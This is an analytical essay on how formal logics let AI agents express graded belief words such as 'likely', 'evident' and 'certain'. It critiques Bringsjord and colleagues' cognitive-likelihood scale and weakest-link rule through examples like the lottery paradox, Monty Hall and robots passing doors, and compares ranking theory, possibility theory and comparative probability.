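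If the agent can't prove a claim, it looks for the smallest change to its knowledge base that would let it do so. It may add statements and remove ones that conflict with them, but the result must be consistent. Adding the claim itself would trivially prove it, so the agent checks whether something simpler would do. The size of the smallest change is the claim's distance from the knowledge base, which is zero if the agent can already prove the claim. Of two claims, the one with the smaller distance is more reasonable.

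An agent can contradict itself if it compares some claims by probability and others by distance. Suppose it can't prove any of three claims: "the driver will stop", which has a probability of 0.9; "it will rain today", which has a probability of 0.8; and "Jack believes that the driver will stop", which has no probability. Suppose also that the claim about rain needs the smallest change and the claim about the driver needs the largest. By probability, the claim about the driver is more reasonable than the one about rain. By distance, the claim about rain is more reasonable than the one about Jack, which is more reasonable than the one about the driver. These comparisons form a cycle, although the ordering is supposed to be transitive. To prevent this, a designer would need a measure of distance that never ranks two claims in the opposite order from their probabilities.

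### The murder example

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example of comparing changes, an agent has to solve a murder. The agent is certain that Alice or Bob did it, that the murderer is whoever owned a particular gun at the time, and that Alice owned the gun earlier. This doesn't prove whether Alice is the murderer, because the gun may have changed hands.

To prove that Alice is the murderer, the agent only has to add that her ownership of the gun didn't change before the murder. To prove that she isn't, it has to add that something happened to make Bob the owner, for instance that Alice sold him the gun. The sale is the more complex addition, so believing that Alice did it is more reasonable than believing that she didn't. The claim that she is the murderer has some presumption in its favor, which is level 2.

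The agent then becomes certain that the gun never changed hands. It can prove that Alice is the murderer without changing its knowledge base, but would have to change it to justify withholding judgment. So the claim is beyond reasonable doubt, or level 3. The paper concludes only this, but by its own rule for drawing conclusions, the claim should also be certain, because every premise in the proof is certain. The two results are consistent, since whatever is certain is also beyond reasonable doubt, but a program that only made the comparison would understate the case against Alice.

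I would be a mistake to read much into the first verdict, since "more complex" describes formulas rather than events.

Suppose Alice is a gun dealer. A sale would then be unremarkable, but the formula that describes it would be no shorter, so the agent would still presume she is guilty unless someone had given it a rule about dealers. The agent in this example is also allowed to consider only these two additions, while a real detective could think of many others, such as a theft or a loan.

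### Claims the agent knows are false

An agent may also have to rank claims that it knows are false, for example when it explains what would have happened if it had acted differently. It can't rank them by probability, because they all have probability 0. But some falsehoods are further than others from what the agent accepts. An agent that knows it didn't rain last week could accept "it rained last week" after a small change to its knowledge base, but it would need a much larger change to accept "the moon is made of cheese". So the claim about rain is more reasonable, even though the agent is sure that both are false.

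This is an advantage over a plain ranking by probability, but the details need work. Under the clauses as written, two claims with probability 0 are tied, because the agent compares probabilities whenever it has them for both claims. To avoid this, a designer would have to leave known falsehoods without a probability. The method also ranks claims like "the car didn't brake", not whole conditionals like "if the car hadn't braked, it would have hit her". To evaluate the conditional, the agent could make the smallest change that lets it prove the car didn't brake, and then check whether a collision follows.

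Finding the smallest change may be very slow because there are so many ways to add and remove statements. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list this among their hard unsolved problems. They also leave the probabilities, the cost of proofs and the measure of change for later work, so their 2017 system is closer to a design than a working program.

### A scale with eleven values

The successor is a logic called the Inductive Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus (IDCEC), which Giancola set out in full in the 2023 dissertation. It replaces the strength factors with cognitive likelihood, a scale from −5 to 5. The names below are those Bringsjord and colleagues published in 2024, next to the 2017 names for the same numbers.

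| Number | Positive value | Negative value | Strength factor in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | certain | certainly not | certain |
| 4 | evident | evidently not | evident |
| 3 | overwhelmingly likely, or beyond reasonable doubt | overwhelmingly unlikely, or beyond reasonable belief | beyond reasonable doubt |
| 2 | likely | unlikely | some presumption in favor |
| 1 | more likely than not | more unlikely than not | acceptable |
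| 0 | counterbalanced | | |

The numbers assigned to these words have changed between versions of the scale. *Novel Intensional Defeasible Reasoning for AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2022) used thirteen values, from −6 to 6, with "very likely" as an extra step. In that version, "evident" was 5 and "overwhelmingly likely" was 4. Two agents built on different versions could misunderstand each other if they exchanged numbers without the words.

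A more important change is how a belief gets its level. In the 2017 work, whether a belief was evident or certain depended on how it compared with everything else the agent might believe. In IDCEC, the level of a basic belief depends on its source, such as seeing something or hearing about it. An agent therefore can't stop knowing one thing by learning something unrelated, which could happen under Chisholm's definitions. It also doesn't need to search for the smallest change to its knowledge base. But somebody has to decide which level each source gives a belief, and that level no longer follows from a comparison that the agent could explain to a user.

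Bringsjord and colleagues insist that the values aren't probabilities. Unlike probability theory, their logic doesn't give every logical truth the top value, because there are infinitely many and people have never thought of most of them. They also state a theorem that if a claim has the value 5, its negation has the value 0. This seems to be a slip, since a rule in their drone example gives the negation the value −5.

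### The published rules

The 2024 paper prints four rules for uncertain belief, a subset of those in the dissertation.

| If the agent | it may believe *p* at level |
|---|---|
| perceives *p* | 4 |
| hears *p* from someone | 1 |
| believed *p* earlier, and can't prove that it no longer does | the same as before |
| has beliefs at levels 0 to 5 that together prove *p* and don't contradict each other | of the weakest of those beliefs |

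The rule in the last row is the weakest-link rule. Suppose a car's camera shows a cyclist signaling left, which gives the car a belief at level 4. Its engineers have put "a cyclist who signals left will turn left" at level 3. The car can then conclude that the cyclist will turn left at level 3, the lower of the two levels. If the car knew about the signal only because a passenger mentioned it, that belief would be at level 1, and so would the conclusion.

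The 2017 system also gave each conclusion the strength of its weakest premise, but by default it did not combine beliefs more than two levels apart. IDCEC drops that limit and instead requires the premises to be consistent.

In 2017, beliefs from perception were given level 5, so an agent that saw a mirage would have been certain that there was water ahead. Bringsjord and colleagues lowered the level to 4 because what we perceive in the outside world may be an illusion, and they reserve 5 for mathematics. The change is sensible, but it seems to leave no place for Chisholm's own example of certainty, "I seem to see a red light".

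It also fits badly with the rest of the logic. IDCEC builds on an older logic for reasoning without uncertainty and keeps its rules that an agent knows whatever it perceives, and that whatever it knows is true. An agent that perceives water can therefore prove that there is water, even though it may believe this only at level 4. If seeing a mirage doesn't count as *perceiving* water, an agent can't tell from its camera image whether it has perceived water or only seems to have, so it can't tell whether the rule for perception applies.

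The rule for hearsay is much cruder. The agent forms a belief at level 1 whether it hears that the bridge is closed from a passenger repeating a rumor or from the engineer who has just closed it. The logic can represent that a passenger is certain of something, but none of the four rules uses that certainty to set the agent's own level of belief. This is a large gap for an agent that is supposed to interpret uncertainty expressions.

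The rule about earlier beliefs fills a gap in Chisholm's 1966 principles concerning memory. A pedestrian who saw a green light at noon can still find it evident a minute later that the light was green at noon. In this logic, statements about the world include the time they describe, so the pedestrian doesn't have to conclude that the light is still green.

### Choosing between arguments

When two arguments lead to opposite conclusions, the agent accepts the stronger one. Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu show this with a standard puzzle about whether Richard Nixon was a pacifist. He was both a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are pacifists but Republicans aren't.

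On the thirteen-value scale, "Quakers are pacifists" gets a 4, since pacifism is part of Quaker doctrine. "Nixon was a Quaker" is rated only more likely than not (1), based on both his parents being Quakers. The argument that he was a pacifist therefore has strength 1. "Republicans are not pacifists" gets a 3, and "Nixon was a Republican" is rated evident (5) because he was registered as one. The argument that he wasn't a pacifist therefore has strength 3, so the agent accepts that conclusion.

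That's a reasonable answer, and anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute. But the formula for "Republicans are not pacifists" covers *every* Republican, while the paper's evidence is that relatively few Republicans call themselves pacifists. The paper uses a fairly strong belief in "all" to stand for "most", so an agent that met one pacifist Republican would have to give up the general claim altogether.

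The Monty Hall problem is a harder test, because most people get it wrong. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a million dollars. The host, who knows where the money is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a donkey, then offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. Suppose the contestant picked Door 1. If the money is there, switching loses. If it is behind Door 2, the host has to open Door 3, so switching wins, and likewise if it is behind Door 3. Switching therefore wins in two cases out of three.

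The popular argument for staying is that two doors are left, so each has a 50 percent chance. In the demonstration by Bringsjord and colleagues, the argument for switching gets the level "evident". It is not "certain" because the agent could misperceive how the game is set up. They find no justification for the 50 percent step except that many people assert it, which makes the step only "more likely than not". The agent accepts the argument for switching because it has the higher level.

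Their program found the proofs for the separate cases, which is useful if the agent has to explain its answer. The ranking is less impressive because it doesn't identify the mistake in the popular argument, which is to ignore that the host knows where the money is and avoids opening that door. The argument ranks lower only because someone classified its key step as hearsay. Its defenders could offer a better reason, and the same paper describes one that persuaded many mathematicians. If one of three evenly matched horses goes lame during a race, the other two are equally likely to win, so there is no point in switching a bet. To reject this reason, the agent has to notice that nobody who knew the winner chose which horse would go lame, which it can't do by looking up a level for horse races.

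The agent could still tell the contestant that the chance of winning by switching is two thirds, and that this is *evident*.

### Drones and a suspicious device

In the last demonstration, an agent called the adjudicator has to judge whether people working on a device in a building are a threat. It receives reports from a high-altitude drone, a low-altitude drone with a camera, and a ground robot with radar that can see through walls. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes an earlier version, in which the adjudicator had to decide whether a military squad's strike on an old hospital that terrorists might be using would do enough good to be justified. The table shows how the adjudicator's belief changed in each version.

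| Report | 2021: the strike would *not* do enough good | 2024: there is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| The high drone detects nobody | 3 | 0 |
| The low drone malfunctions (2021) or flies into dust (2024) | 2 | 0 |
| The radar finds two people with a suspicious object | 1 | 1 |
| The low drone sees that the object is a car engine | 3 | −2 |

The 2021 adjudicator rated how reasonable a claim was essentially by counting the agents who believed it. A claim needed one believer to reach level 1 and the agreement of every agent to reach level 4. This method gives a faulty sensor the same weight as a good one, and it doesn't account for whether two agents rely on the same information.

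The high drone shows another weakness of that version. It detected nobody and therefore wrongly believed that nobody was inside. In 2024, the same lack of evidence leaves the adjudicator at 0, "counterbalanced". This is more cautious, but 0 can then mean either no evidence or equally good evidence on both sides.

The 2024 adjudicator also gives the sensors different weights. It multiplies each report's level by one half for the low drone and by one quarter for the others, then takes the highest result. The radar's report is a perception, so it starts at 4 and becomes 4 × ¼ = 1, "more likely than not". (The printed formula has the radar perceiving that there is *no* threat, presumably by mistake.) When the dust clears, the low drone's report of no threat counts for 4 × ½ = 2. "No threat" at level 2 is the same as "threat" at −2, or "unlikely".

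The radar's report still supports a threat at level 1, so the final answer depends on the adjudicator preferring the stronger conclusion. If the adjudicator had used the ordinary rule for hearsay, both reports would have counted at level 1 and they would have tied.

The weights largely determine the result, but they seem at odds with the claim that the levels aren't quantities like probabilities. Multiplying by one quarter makes sense only if "evident" is in some way four times as strong as "more likely than not". A radar report at level 3 would give 0.75, which isn't on the scale. Taking the highest result also means that a second radar would add nothing, even if it found the device independently. Agreement between two sources would never move this adjudicator from "likely" to "overwhelmingly likely", even if it should.

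### What the programs did

The group has written two programs for these logics. ShadowProver searches for proofs that don't involve uncertainty, and ShadowAdjudicator finds and compares arguments that have levels. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues reported that ShadowProver took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds for each report from a drone or robot, and that they had implemented only part of the reasoning. In the 2024 demonstrations, no run took more than 3 seconds on an Apple laptop.

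These times are encouraging for small examples, but they don't show how the programs would perform on the knowledge base of a real car. No program can determine for every statement in such a logic whether a proof exists, so the group stops each search after a set time limit. None of the 2024 runs came close to that limit.

A time limit could matter more in a larger system, because two of the rules depend on *not* finding a proof. The agent keeps an old belief unless it can prove that it should drop it, and combines premises unless it can prove that they conflict. If a search runs out of time and the agent assumes that no proof exists, it might keep an outdated belief.

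The drones existed only in a simulated grid world, where special tiles stood for the people and the device. The 2021 paper acknowledges that it takes the drones' perception for granted, and that critics would object to having to write the agent's knowledge by hand. Its authors hoped to draw on existing databases of facts instead. In the 2024 paper, a physical robot with real cameras solved a puzzle with colored shapes, but failed when a fog machine hid some of the clues. The robot either found a proof or didn't, so the test provides little evidence about the levels in between.

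In these papers, the group did not test whether people use the levels this way. Giancola and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their approach was adequate for AI, but would not be adequate as an account of human thinking until experiments with people supported it.

One of Giancola and colleagues' examples suggests that an agent may call a conclusion "certain" when people would not. The agent learns that if Mary has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she does have an essay to finish. It also learns that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library. The first two statements logically imply that Mary will study there, so the agent is certain of it. In a 1989 experiment with a similar problem, the psychologist Ruth Byrne found that the statement about the library staying open made most people stop drawing this conclusion. Giancola and colleagues treat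 that as a mistake, but people may well have taken the statement as a hint that the library could be closed. If so, someone who hears the agent call it "certain" that Mary will be there might reasonably ask whether the agent knows the library will be open.

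## Do the rules of this logic give sensible conclusions?

We can check the rules themselves without experiments with people, because in some cases the right answer is fairly clear. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reported that their system solves one such case, the lottery paradox, but they don't discuss the objections to that solution given below. Neither their paper nor the 2024 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues includes the other two tests, one in which a robot has to get through twenty doors and one in which two witnesses agree.

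### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. In the version that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use, a fair lottery has a trillion tickets and exactly one will win. An agent that knows this should believe that some ticket will win. But ticket 1 is less likely to win than you are to be crushed by a door falling off a passing 747 when you step outside. You rationally believe that won't happen, so the agent should presumably believe that ticket 1 will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If the agent combines these beliefs, it concludes that no ticket will win.

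In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven presents this as a conflict between three principles. The first is that it is rational to believe whatever is probable enough. The second is that if it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe both together. The third is that it isn't rational to believe a contradiction.

Philosophers disagree about which principle to give up. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives up the principle that beliefs can be combined. On this view, if a lottery is only just large enough to justify a plain "no" to "Will ticket 1 win?", the answer to "Will tickets 1 and 2 both lose?" is "I don't know", followed by the probability. Smith, in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, keeps that principle and denies that long odds alone justify believing that a ticket has lost. Littlejohn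 (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, argues that it can be rational to believe several claims while knowing that they can't all be true.

### The 2017 solution

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord let the agent keep all these beliefs but give them different strengths. The agent is certain (level 5) that some ticket will win, because this follows from the description of the lottery. Each ticket is more likely to lose than to win, so "ticket 1 will lose" has some presumption in its favor (level 2). By the weakest-link rule, "no ticket will win" is also at level 2. The agent now believes a claim and its negation, which is dangerous because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. But by default the system doesn't combine beliefs more than two levels apart, so it never combines these two.

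This conflicts with the same paper's theorem that a belief at any level is also a belief at every lower level. If the agent believes at level 5 that some ticket will win, it also believes this at level 2. That leaves no gap between the level 2 belief and "no ticket will win", so the agent can combine them and conclude, at level 2, that the moon is made of cheese.

The definition of level 2 rules out the pair as well. A claim is at level 2 if believing it is more reasonable than believing its negation. So believing that some ticket will win would have to be more reasonable than believing that none will, and also less reasonable. The paper even has a separate condition against believing a claim and its negation at the same level. (As printed, that condition goes too far. It also requires the agent to believe one or the other at every level, so an agent that isn't certain a coin will land tails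 has to be certain it will land heads.)

Trying to rescue the solution by letting only a belief's highest level count when the agent combines beliefs would block the last step of the paper's own argument. To get from "tickets 1 to one trillion will all lose" to "no ticket will win", the agent needs to know that there are no other tickets. That comes from the description of the lottery, which is at level 5, while the beliefs about the tickets are at level 2. The restriction would also interfere with ordinary reasoning. An agent that is certain that a shop closes at five, and has some presumption that it is already past five, couldn't conclude, even weakly, that the shop is closed.

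The solution also depends on putting "ticket 1 will lose" at level 2, the same level as a claim with a probability of 0.51. The comparison with the falling door suggests that the claim is at least beyond reasonable doubt, which is level 3. Level 3 is close enough to level 5 for the agent to combine the beliefs.

The size of the lottery doesn't matter much. With three tickets, each has a two-thirds chance of losing, so each "will lose" is at level 2. The weakest-link rule puts "all three will lose" at level 2 as well, even though they can't all lose. *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning* (2013) finds a similar fault in an earlier logic that used defaults instead of numbers. If each of a million claims has some small chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be up to a million times larger. Neither the earlier logic nor the weakest-link rule keeps track of these chances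 of error. In the earlier logic, "no one will win" therefore followed from "this person won't win", said of each person.

### A wrong symbol in "evident"

The 2017 definition of "evident" contains what looks like a misprint. For a claim to be evident, *every* claim that is more reasonable to believe has to be certain. But the formula uses the symbol for "there is":

B⁴(p) if and only if B³(p), and **there is** a q such that: if B(q) > B(p), then B⁵(q)

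Read literally, the formula requires only one q for which the "if ... then" statement is true. In logic, such a statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If we choose p itself as q, the "if" part is false, because no claim is more reasonable than itself. The extra requirement is therefore always met, and everything beyond reasonable doubt is evident. A program that copied the formula would treat "evident" and "beyond reasonable doubt" as the same level.

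Replacing "there is" with "for every" gives Chisholm's definition, but that definition is still awkward when the agent ranks beliefs by probability. Suppose the agent also has a ticket in a lottery with two trillion tickets. "My ticket in the bigger lottery will lose" is slightly more probable than "ticket 1 will lose", but it isn't certain, because "some ticket will win" is more probable still. So "ticket 1 will lose" isn't evident. Smith might not mind this result, but it is strange that the existence of another lottery is enough to establish it.

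### Do the later rules do better?

IDCEC requires consistent premises instead of limiting the gaps between levels, and it excludes the pair of beliefs from 2017. If a claim is certain, its negation is at level 0 or −5, depending on which printed rule one follows, but never at level 2.

The consistency requirement is of limited help because it applies only to the premises that an argument uses. None of the four published rules converts a probability into a level, so suppose a designer assigns level 4 to "exactly one ticket will win" and level 3 to each claim that "this ticket will lose". The agent can consistently combine the claims that each ticket will lose with the claim that there are no other tickets, as long as it leaves out the premise that one will win. It can therefore still conclude, at level 3, that no ticket will win. But it has a stronger reason to believe that one will, so it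 gives up the weaker conclusion. This correct result comes from comparing the arguments, not from the consistency requirement.

It is harder to reach a sensible conclusion about an individual ticket. The agent can combine "exactly one ticket will win" with its beliefs that each ticket other than ticket 1 will lose. These premises are consistent, and they prove at level 3 that ticket 1 will win. That conclusion is as strong as the agent's belief that ticket 1 will lose, and the same argument works for every ticket.

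The philosopher John Pollock, who built a reasoning program called OSCAR, would have accepted this tie. He calls it "collective defeat" in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001). The agent can't believe that every ticket will lose, and has no reason to prefer one ticket to another, so it should withhold judgment about each.

This is at least consistent, but it can make an agent less useful. Suppose a delivery robot knows that exactly one of the twenty doors in a building is locked, but not which one. Each door has a 95 percent chance of being unlocked. If someone asks whether door 7 is unlocked, the robot has to say it has no opinion, even though "probably" would be true and helpful.

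### Twenty doors

Now suppose the robot doesn't know how many doors are locked. Each is still 95 percent likely to be open, independently of the others, and the robot has to get through all twenty. The chance that all are open is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If the robot believes at level 3 that each door is open, then under the weakest-link rule it also believes at level 3 that the whole route is clear. It would say that the route is clear beyond reasonable doubt, but it would be wrong about 64 percent of the time.

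Comparing arguments doesn't help here, because the robot has no argument that a door is locked. The consistency requirement doesn't help either, since all twenty doors could be open. Bringsjord and colleagues could reply that the levels aren't probabilities, so level 3 need not mean 95 percent. But whatever level 3 means, the robot uses the same words for a claim that is wrong one time in twenty and one that is wrong almost two times in three. A person who relies on those words will sometimes be badly misled.

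The correct answer depends on how the doors are related, which the rule doesn't take into account:

| Each door is 95 percent likely to be open, and | Chance that all twenty are open |
|---|---|
| one switch unlocks or locks them all | 95% |
| they are independent | 36% |
| exactly one is always locked | 0% |

A route can't be more likely to be clear than any single door on it, so the whole route is at most 95 percent likely to be clear. The weakest-link rule in effect always assumes this best case. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes this rule from the milder principle that an argument should be *no stronger* than its weakest part. Multiplying the strengths of the parts satisfies the milder principle but not the weakest-link rule. An agent that wants to avoid overstating its conclusions needs the milder principle but has no obvious need for the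 stricter rule.

### Pollock's defense of the weakest link

Pollock knew that the weakest-link rule conflicts with probability, and thought this counted against probability. If an engineer has 100 independent measurements, each 99 percent likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 37 percent. But engineers don't hesitate to use 100 measurements to calculate the size of a girder. Pollock argued that they could never be justified in doing so if justification behaved like probability.

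I think this example is weaker than it looks, because a girder doesn't need every measurement to be right.

Engineers add a safety margin, so the bridge stays up even if a few measurements are slightly off. The robot has no such margin, so a single locked door is enough to stop it.

Pollock gives a better argument, based on what an agent can compute, in *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* (2010). To multiply strengths, an agent has to know whether its premises are independent. It shouldn't become less sure of a claim just because it used the claim twice, or used "P and Q" and then "Q and P". Those cases are easy to spot, but others aren't, and no program can determine for every pair of statements in first-order logic whether they are equivalent. An agent also has to work out the strength of its beliefs quickly, in the background, while it reasons. Pollock concludes that it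 should take the minimum of the premises' strengths.

This is a problem for multiplying, but an agent could add up the chances of error instead. If each door has a 5 percent chance of being locked, the chance that at least one of two doors is locked is at most 10 percent, whether or not the doors are independent. This method can be far too cautious. For twenty doors the limit reaches 100 percent, so the agent can't promise anything about the route. It would also count a repeated premise twice. Still, an agent that sometimes underrates a long argument seems safer than one that often overrates it, at least when a mistake would be serious.

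### Two witnesses who agree

The weakest-link rule makes the agent too confident in long arguments, but the rule for hearsay can make it too hesitant. Suppose two people independently tell the robot that an elevator is broken. Before the reports, the elevator was as likely to be broken as not, and each report is four times as likely if it is broken as if it isn't. The first report raises the odds that it is broken to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. The second raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent.

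Under the published rules, each report gives the robot a belief at level 1, "more likely than not". No rule raises the level when reports agree, so it would stay at 1 even after ten reports. That limit helped Bringsjord and colleagues in the Monty Hall problem, where many people make the same wrong claim, probably because they all made the same mistake. The 2021 system, which counts believers, gives agreement too much weight.

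Pollock also denied that separate arguments for a conclusion add up, but his explanation doesn't support staying at level 1. In one of his examples, Carlos comes in from outside and says that it is raining, and then Susan says so too. We know from experience that two people who report the same thing more or less independently are usually right. This gives us a third argument, based on both reports together, that is stronger than either of the others. Agreement can also make a claim less likely. Bill and Stew are each reliable alone, but they like to play jokes together. If they both say that it is raining in Tucson in June, we should probably doubt it.

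So how much a second report adds depends on the people who make it. That seems right, and it would stop an agent from automatically turning two reports of "likely" into "very likely". But the agent needs to know how often such pairs of reports are correct, and none of the four published rules lets it use that information.

Sometimes nobody has the information needed to combine two pieces of evidence. Pollock imagines a patient, Herman, whose symptoms give him a 60 percent chance of being lactose intolerant. For people with these symptoms, a positive result on one test raises the chance to 70 percent, and a positive result on another raises it to 75 percent. Nobody has studied people who test positive on both. Pollock admits that we would expect two positive results to be better evidence than one, but he sees no general way to compute how much better, so he would count only the stronger argument.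 If the tests make their errors independently, the chance is about 82 percent. An agent could report that figure as long as it also stated the assumption.

### When the witnesses disagree

When two arguments conflict, IDCEC accepts the stronger one. Pollock held a similar view until 2001, when he decided that the weaker argument should still weaken the stronger one. His later paper gives the example of Jones, a weather forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time and predicts rain. Smith, who forecasts from an aching bunion and is right 80 percent of the time, says it won't rain. We might still weakly believe Jones, but if Smith were right 89 percent of the time, we should hardly believe either.

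Probability gives much the same answer. If the chance of rain was 50 percent beforehand and the two forecasters err independently, it is now about 69 percent in the first case and 53 percent in the second. The published rule for hearsay would put both forecasts at level 1 in either case, so they would tie.

Pollock proposes subtracting the strength of the weaker argument from that of the stronger. In the 2024 drone example, subtracting the radar's 1 from the low drone's 2 would give the adjudicator −1, "more unlikely than not", instead of −2, "unlikely". That is a more cautious answer for people deciding whether a device is a bomb.

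## What else could the words stand for in a formal system?

Under the weakest-link rule, the robot called a route of twenty doors clear beyond reasonable doubt, even though it would probably meet a locked door. Other formal systems define "likely" and "certain" differently, and they handle combinations of uncertain claims differently. Suppose a delivery robot can reach the third floor only if the front door is unlocked and the elevator is working. Each condition has a probability of 0.8, independent of the other, so the probability of both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Should the robot say it is likely to get there?

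### A cut-off on probability

The simplest proposal is that "likely" applies to any claim whose probability is above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, the door is likely to be unlocked and the elevator is likely to be working, but it isn't likely that both are true. A cut-off of 0.5 makes both together likely, but if the robot needs four such things to go right, the chance falls to about 0.41. Any cut-off below 1 fails in the same way once enough claims are combined. If "certain" means a probability of exactly 1, two certain claims are also certain together, but the robot could hardly ever use the word. With a cut-off of 0.99 instead, two independent claims that just reach it have a joint probability of only 0.98.

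Whether this is a fault depends on the word. "The door is likely unlocked and the elevator is likely working, but it isn't likely that both are" sounds sensible. But someone who sincerely says "I believe p" and "I believe q", and then refuses to accept "I believe p and q", has gone back on what they said, as Lauer points out in *‘I believe’ in a ranking-theoretic analysis of ‘believe’*. A probability cut-off can't explain this. "Evident" seems closer to "believe" than to "likely", since it would be odd to call each of two claims evident but not the two together.

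The cut-off for "likely" may also vary with context. *Talking about probability* (2015) treats it this way, partly because people's willingness to call an event likely depends on how many alternatives they have in mind. For example, a horse with a 40 percent chance might sound like a likely winner against ten rivals with 6 percent each, but not against a single rival with 60 percent. An agent with one fixed cut-off would then sometimes misunderstand people even if it knew every probability.

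### Ranks of disbelief

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn designed ranking theory for "believe" rather than "likely". *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, defines a rank as a whole number that measures how strongly an agent *disbelieves* a claim. A claim with rank 0 isn't disbelieved at all, and a contradiction has an infinite rank. The agent believes a claim if its negation has a rank above 0, and suspends judgment if the claim and its negation both have rank 0.

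With κ for the rank, the main rules are:

- κ(A or B) = the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B)
- κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B, supposing A)

These rules resemble those of probability, with the minimum in place of addition and addition in place of multiplication. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1992) uses this resemblance to interpret ranks as orders of magnitude. A claim of rank *n* has a probability of roughly ε to the power *n*, where ε is a very small number. If ε is one in a thousand, rank 2 means about one in a million. Goldszmidt and Pearl suggest calling a claim "believed" if its negation has rank 1, "strongly believed" if the negation has rank 2, and "very strongly believed" if the negation has rank 3.

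The robot's 0.2 chance of a locked door isn't very small, so the translation is rough. If ε is 0.1, the closest power of ε is 0.1 itself, so "the door is locked" has rank 1, as does "the elevator is broken". The rank of "at least one of them fails" is the smaller of these two ranks, which is also 1. The robot's belief that it can reach the third floor is therefore exactly as firm as its belief that the door is unlocked and its belief that the elevator works, which is the weakest-link rule again. If the robot had instead rounded the true probability of at least one failure, 0.36, it would have gotten rank 0 and suspended judgment.

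The approximation works better for rare events. If the door and the elevator each fail one time in a million, at least one of them fails about two times in a million, which is still the same order of magnitude. Goldszmidt and Pearl accept that in their system many small probabilities never add up to a large one, and mention the lottery paradox as an example.

In return, the agent's beliefs are always consistent, and it believes whatever follows from them. This remains true if a designer reserves "believe" for claims whose negations have a rank above a chosen number, such as 3. A designer could therefore set a different threshold for each of several words, and any word that applied to two claims would also apply to their conjunction. Lauer uses two such thresholds to explain hedging. A speaker who asserts "it's raining" commits to a higher rank than one who says "I believe it's raining", so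 the longer sentence can suggest some doubt.

Ranks also handle agreement between witnesses better than the published rules for cognitive likelihood do. Subtracting the rank of a claim from the rank of its negation gives a number that is positive for belief and negative for disbelief. Each independent report in favor of the claim adds its strength to this number. If two people independently tell the robot that the elevator is broken, and each report has strength 1, the number rises from 0 to 1 and then to 2. But if the evidence consists of two if-then rules with the same conclusion, Goldszmidt and Pearl's system uses only the stronger rule, because it has no information that the reasons are independent.

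They also show that an agent needs to know more than the strength of a report to decide how to use it. Suppose we are giving a party and believe that if Mary comes, Bill will stay home. Mary is very well dressed, so we expect her and not Bill. Then a friend tells us they have a strong hunch that Bill will come. If the friend doesn't know about Mary, the hunch is separate evidence, and in their example it exactly cancels our earlier expectation, leaving us undecided about both guests. But if the friend has already considered everything we know, we should accept their conclusion and infer that Mary will stay away. An agent that hears "Bill will very likely come" should find out whether the speaker is offering separate evidence or a conclusion that already accounts for what the agent knows.

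Ranks also let an agent change its mind. In an example from Kern-Isberner and colleagues, an agent learns that Tweetie is a bird and concludes that it can fly. The agent then learns, more tentatively, that Tweetie is a penguin, and concludes that it can't fly. Each piece of evidence shifts some ranks by only a finite amount. If "certain" means that the negation has an infinite rank, ordinary evidence can never make the agent certain. This is probably a good thing, because no finite shift could undo that certainty.

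Goldszmidt and Pearl's system takes fairly little computation. After some preparation, the number of consistency checks it needs to answer a question grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, although a single check can be slow if the rules are complicated.

It is less clear that people think in ranks. Kern-Isberner and colleagues report a lack of direct experiments, and suggest this is partly because a scale from zero to infinity has no natural place to divide weak disbelief from strong. Ranks alone also don't explain why people hesitate to conclude that Mary will study in the library once someone mentions its opening hours. Explaining that requires extra assumptions about what people already know about libraries.

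### Possibility and necessity

Possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh began and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed, gives each claim a possibility and a necessity, both from 0 to 1. A claim has possibility 1 if nothing counts against it and possibility 0 if the agent rules it out. A claim's necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. The possibility of "A or B" is the higher of the two possibilities, and the necessity of "A and B" is the lower of the two necessities.

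"Certain" would mean a necessity of 1. If the robot gives each of its two claims a necessity of 0.8, it also gives 0.8 to the claim that both are true. A user who sees that number will probably think the robot has an 80 percent chance of getting to the third floor, when the chance is 64 percent.

An agent represents complete ignorance about a claim by giving possibility 1 to both the claim and its negation. It also gives possibility 1 to both heads and tails for a fair coin, because the theory requires at least one of them to have possibility 1 and there is no reason to favor either. The agent therefore can't use these degrees, or ranks, to distinguish the coin from an unfamiliar court case.

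Kern-Isberner and colleagues consider possibility theory mathematically equivalent to ranking theory. Possibility theory differs in that its developers deliberately left open what the degrees mean, so it isn't settled how possible one claim is given that another is true. Until that is settled, an agent doesn't know how much a second witness should add. Agents can still use the degrees to settle conflicts. In *Using arguments for making decisions* (2012), an agent compares arguments by their level of certainty, accepts some, rejects those that the accepted ones defeat, and leaves the rest undecided.

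### "At least as likely as", without numbers

Suppose Paula and Quinn each claim to own a dog that someone has found. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022) remarks that "I am 65% confident that the dog is Paula's" sounds bizarre, but that we can often tell whose evidence is better. A comparative ordering represents only such comparisons. A claim is "likely" if it is more likely than its negation, and "certain" could mean that it is as likely as a logical truth.

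Under what conditions does such an ordering match a probability? The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed conditions that now form the standard starting point:

- Any two claims are comparable, and if A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
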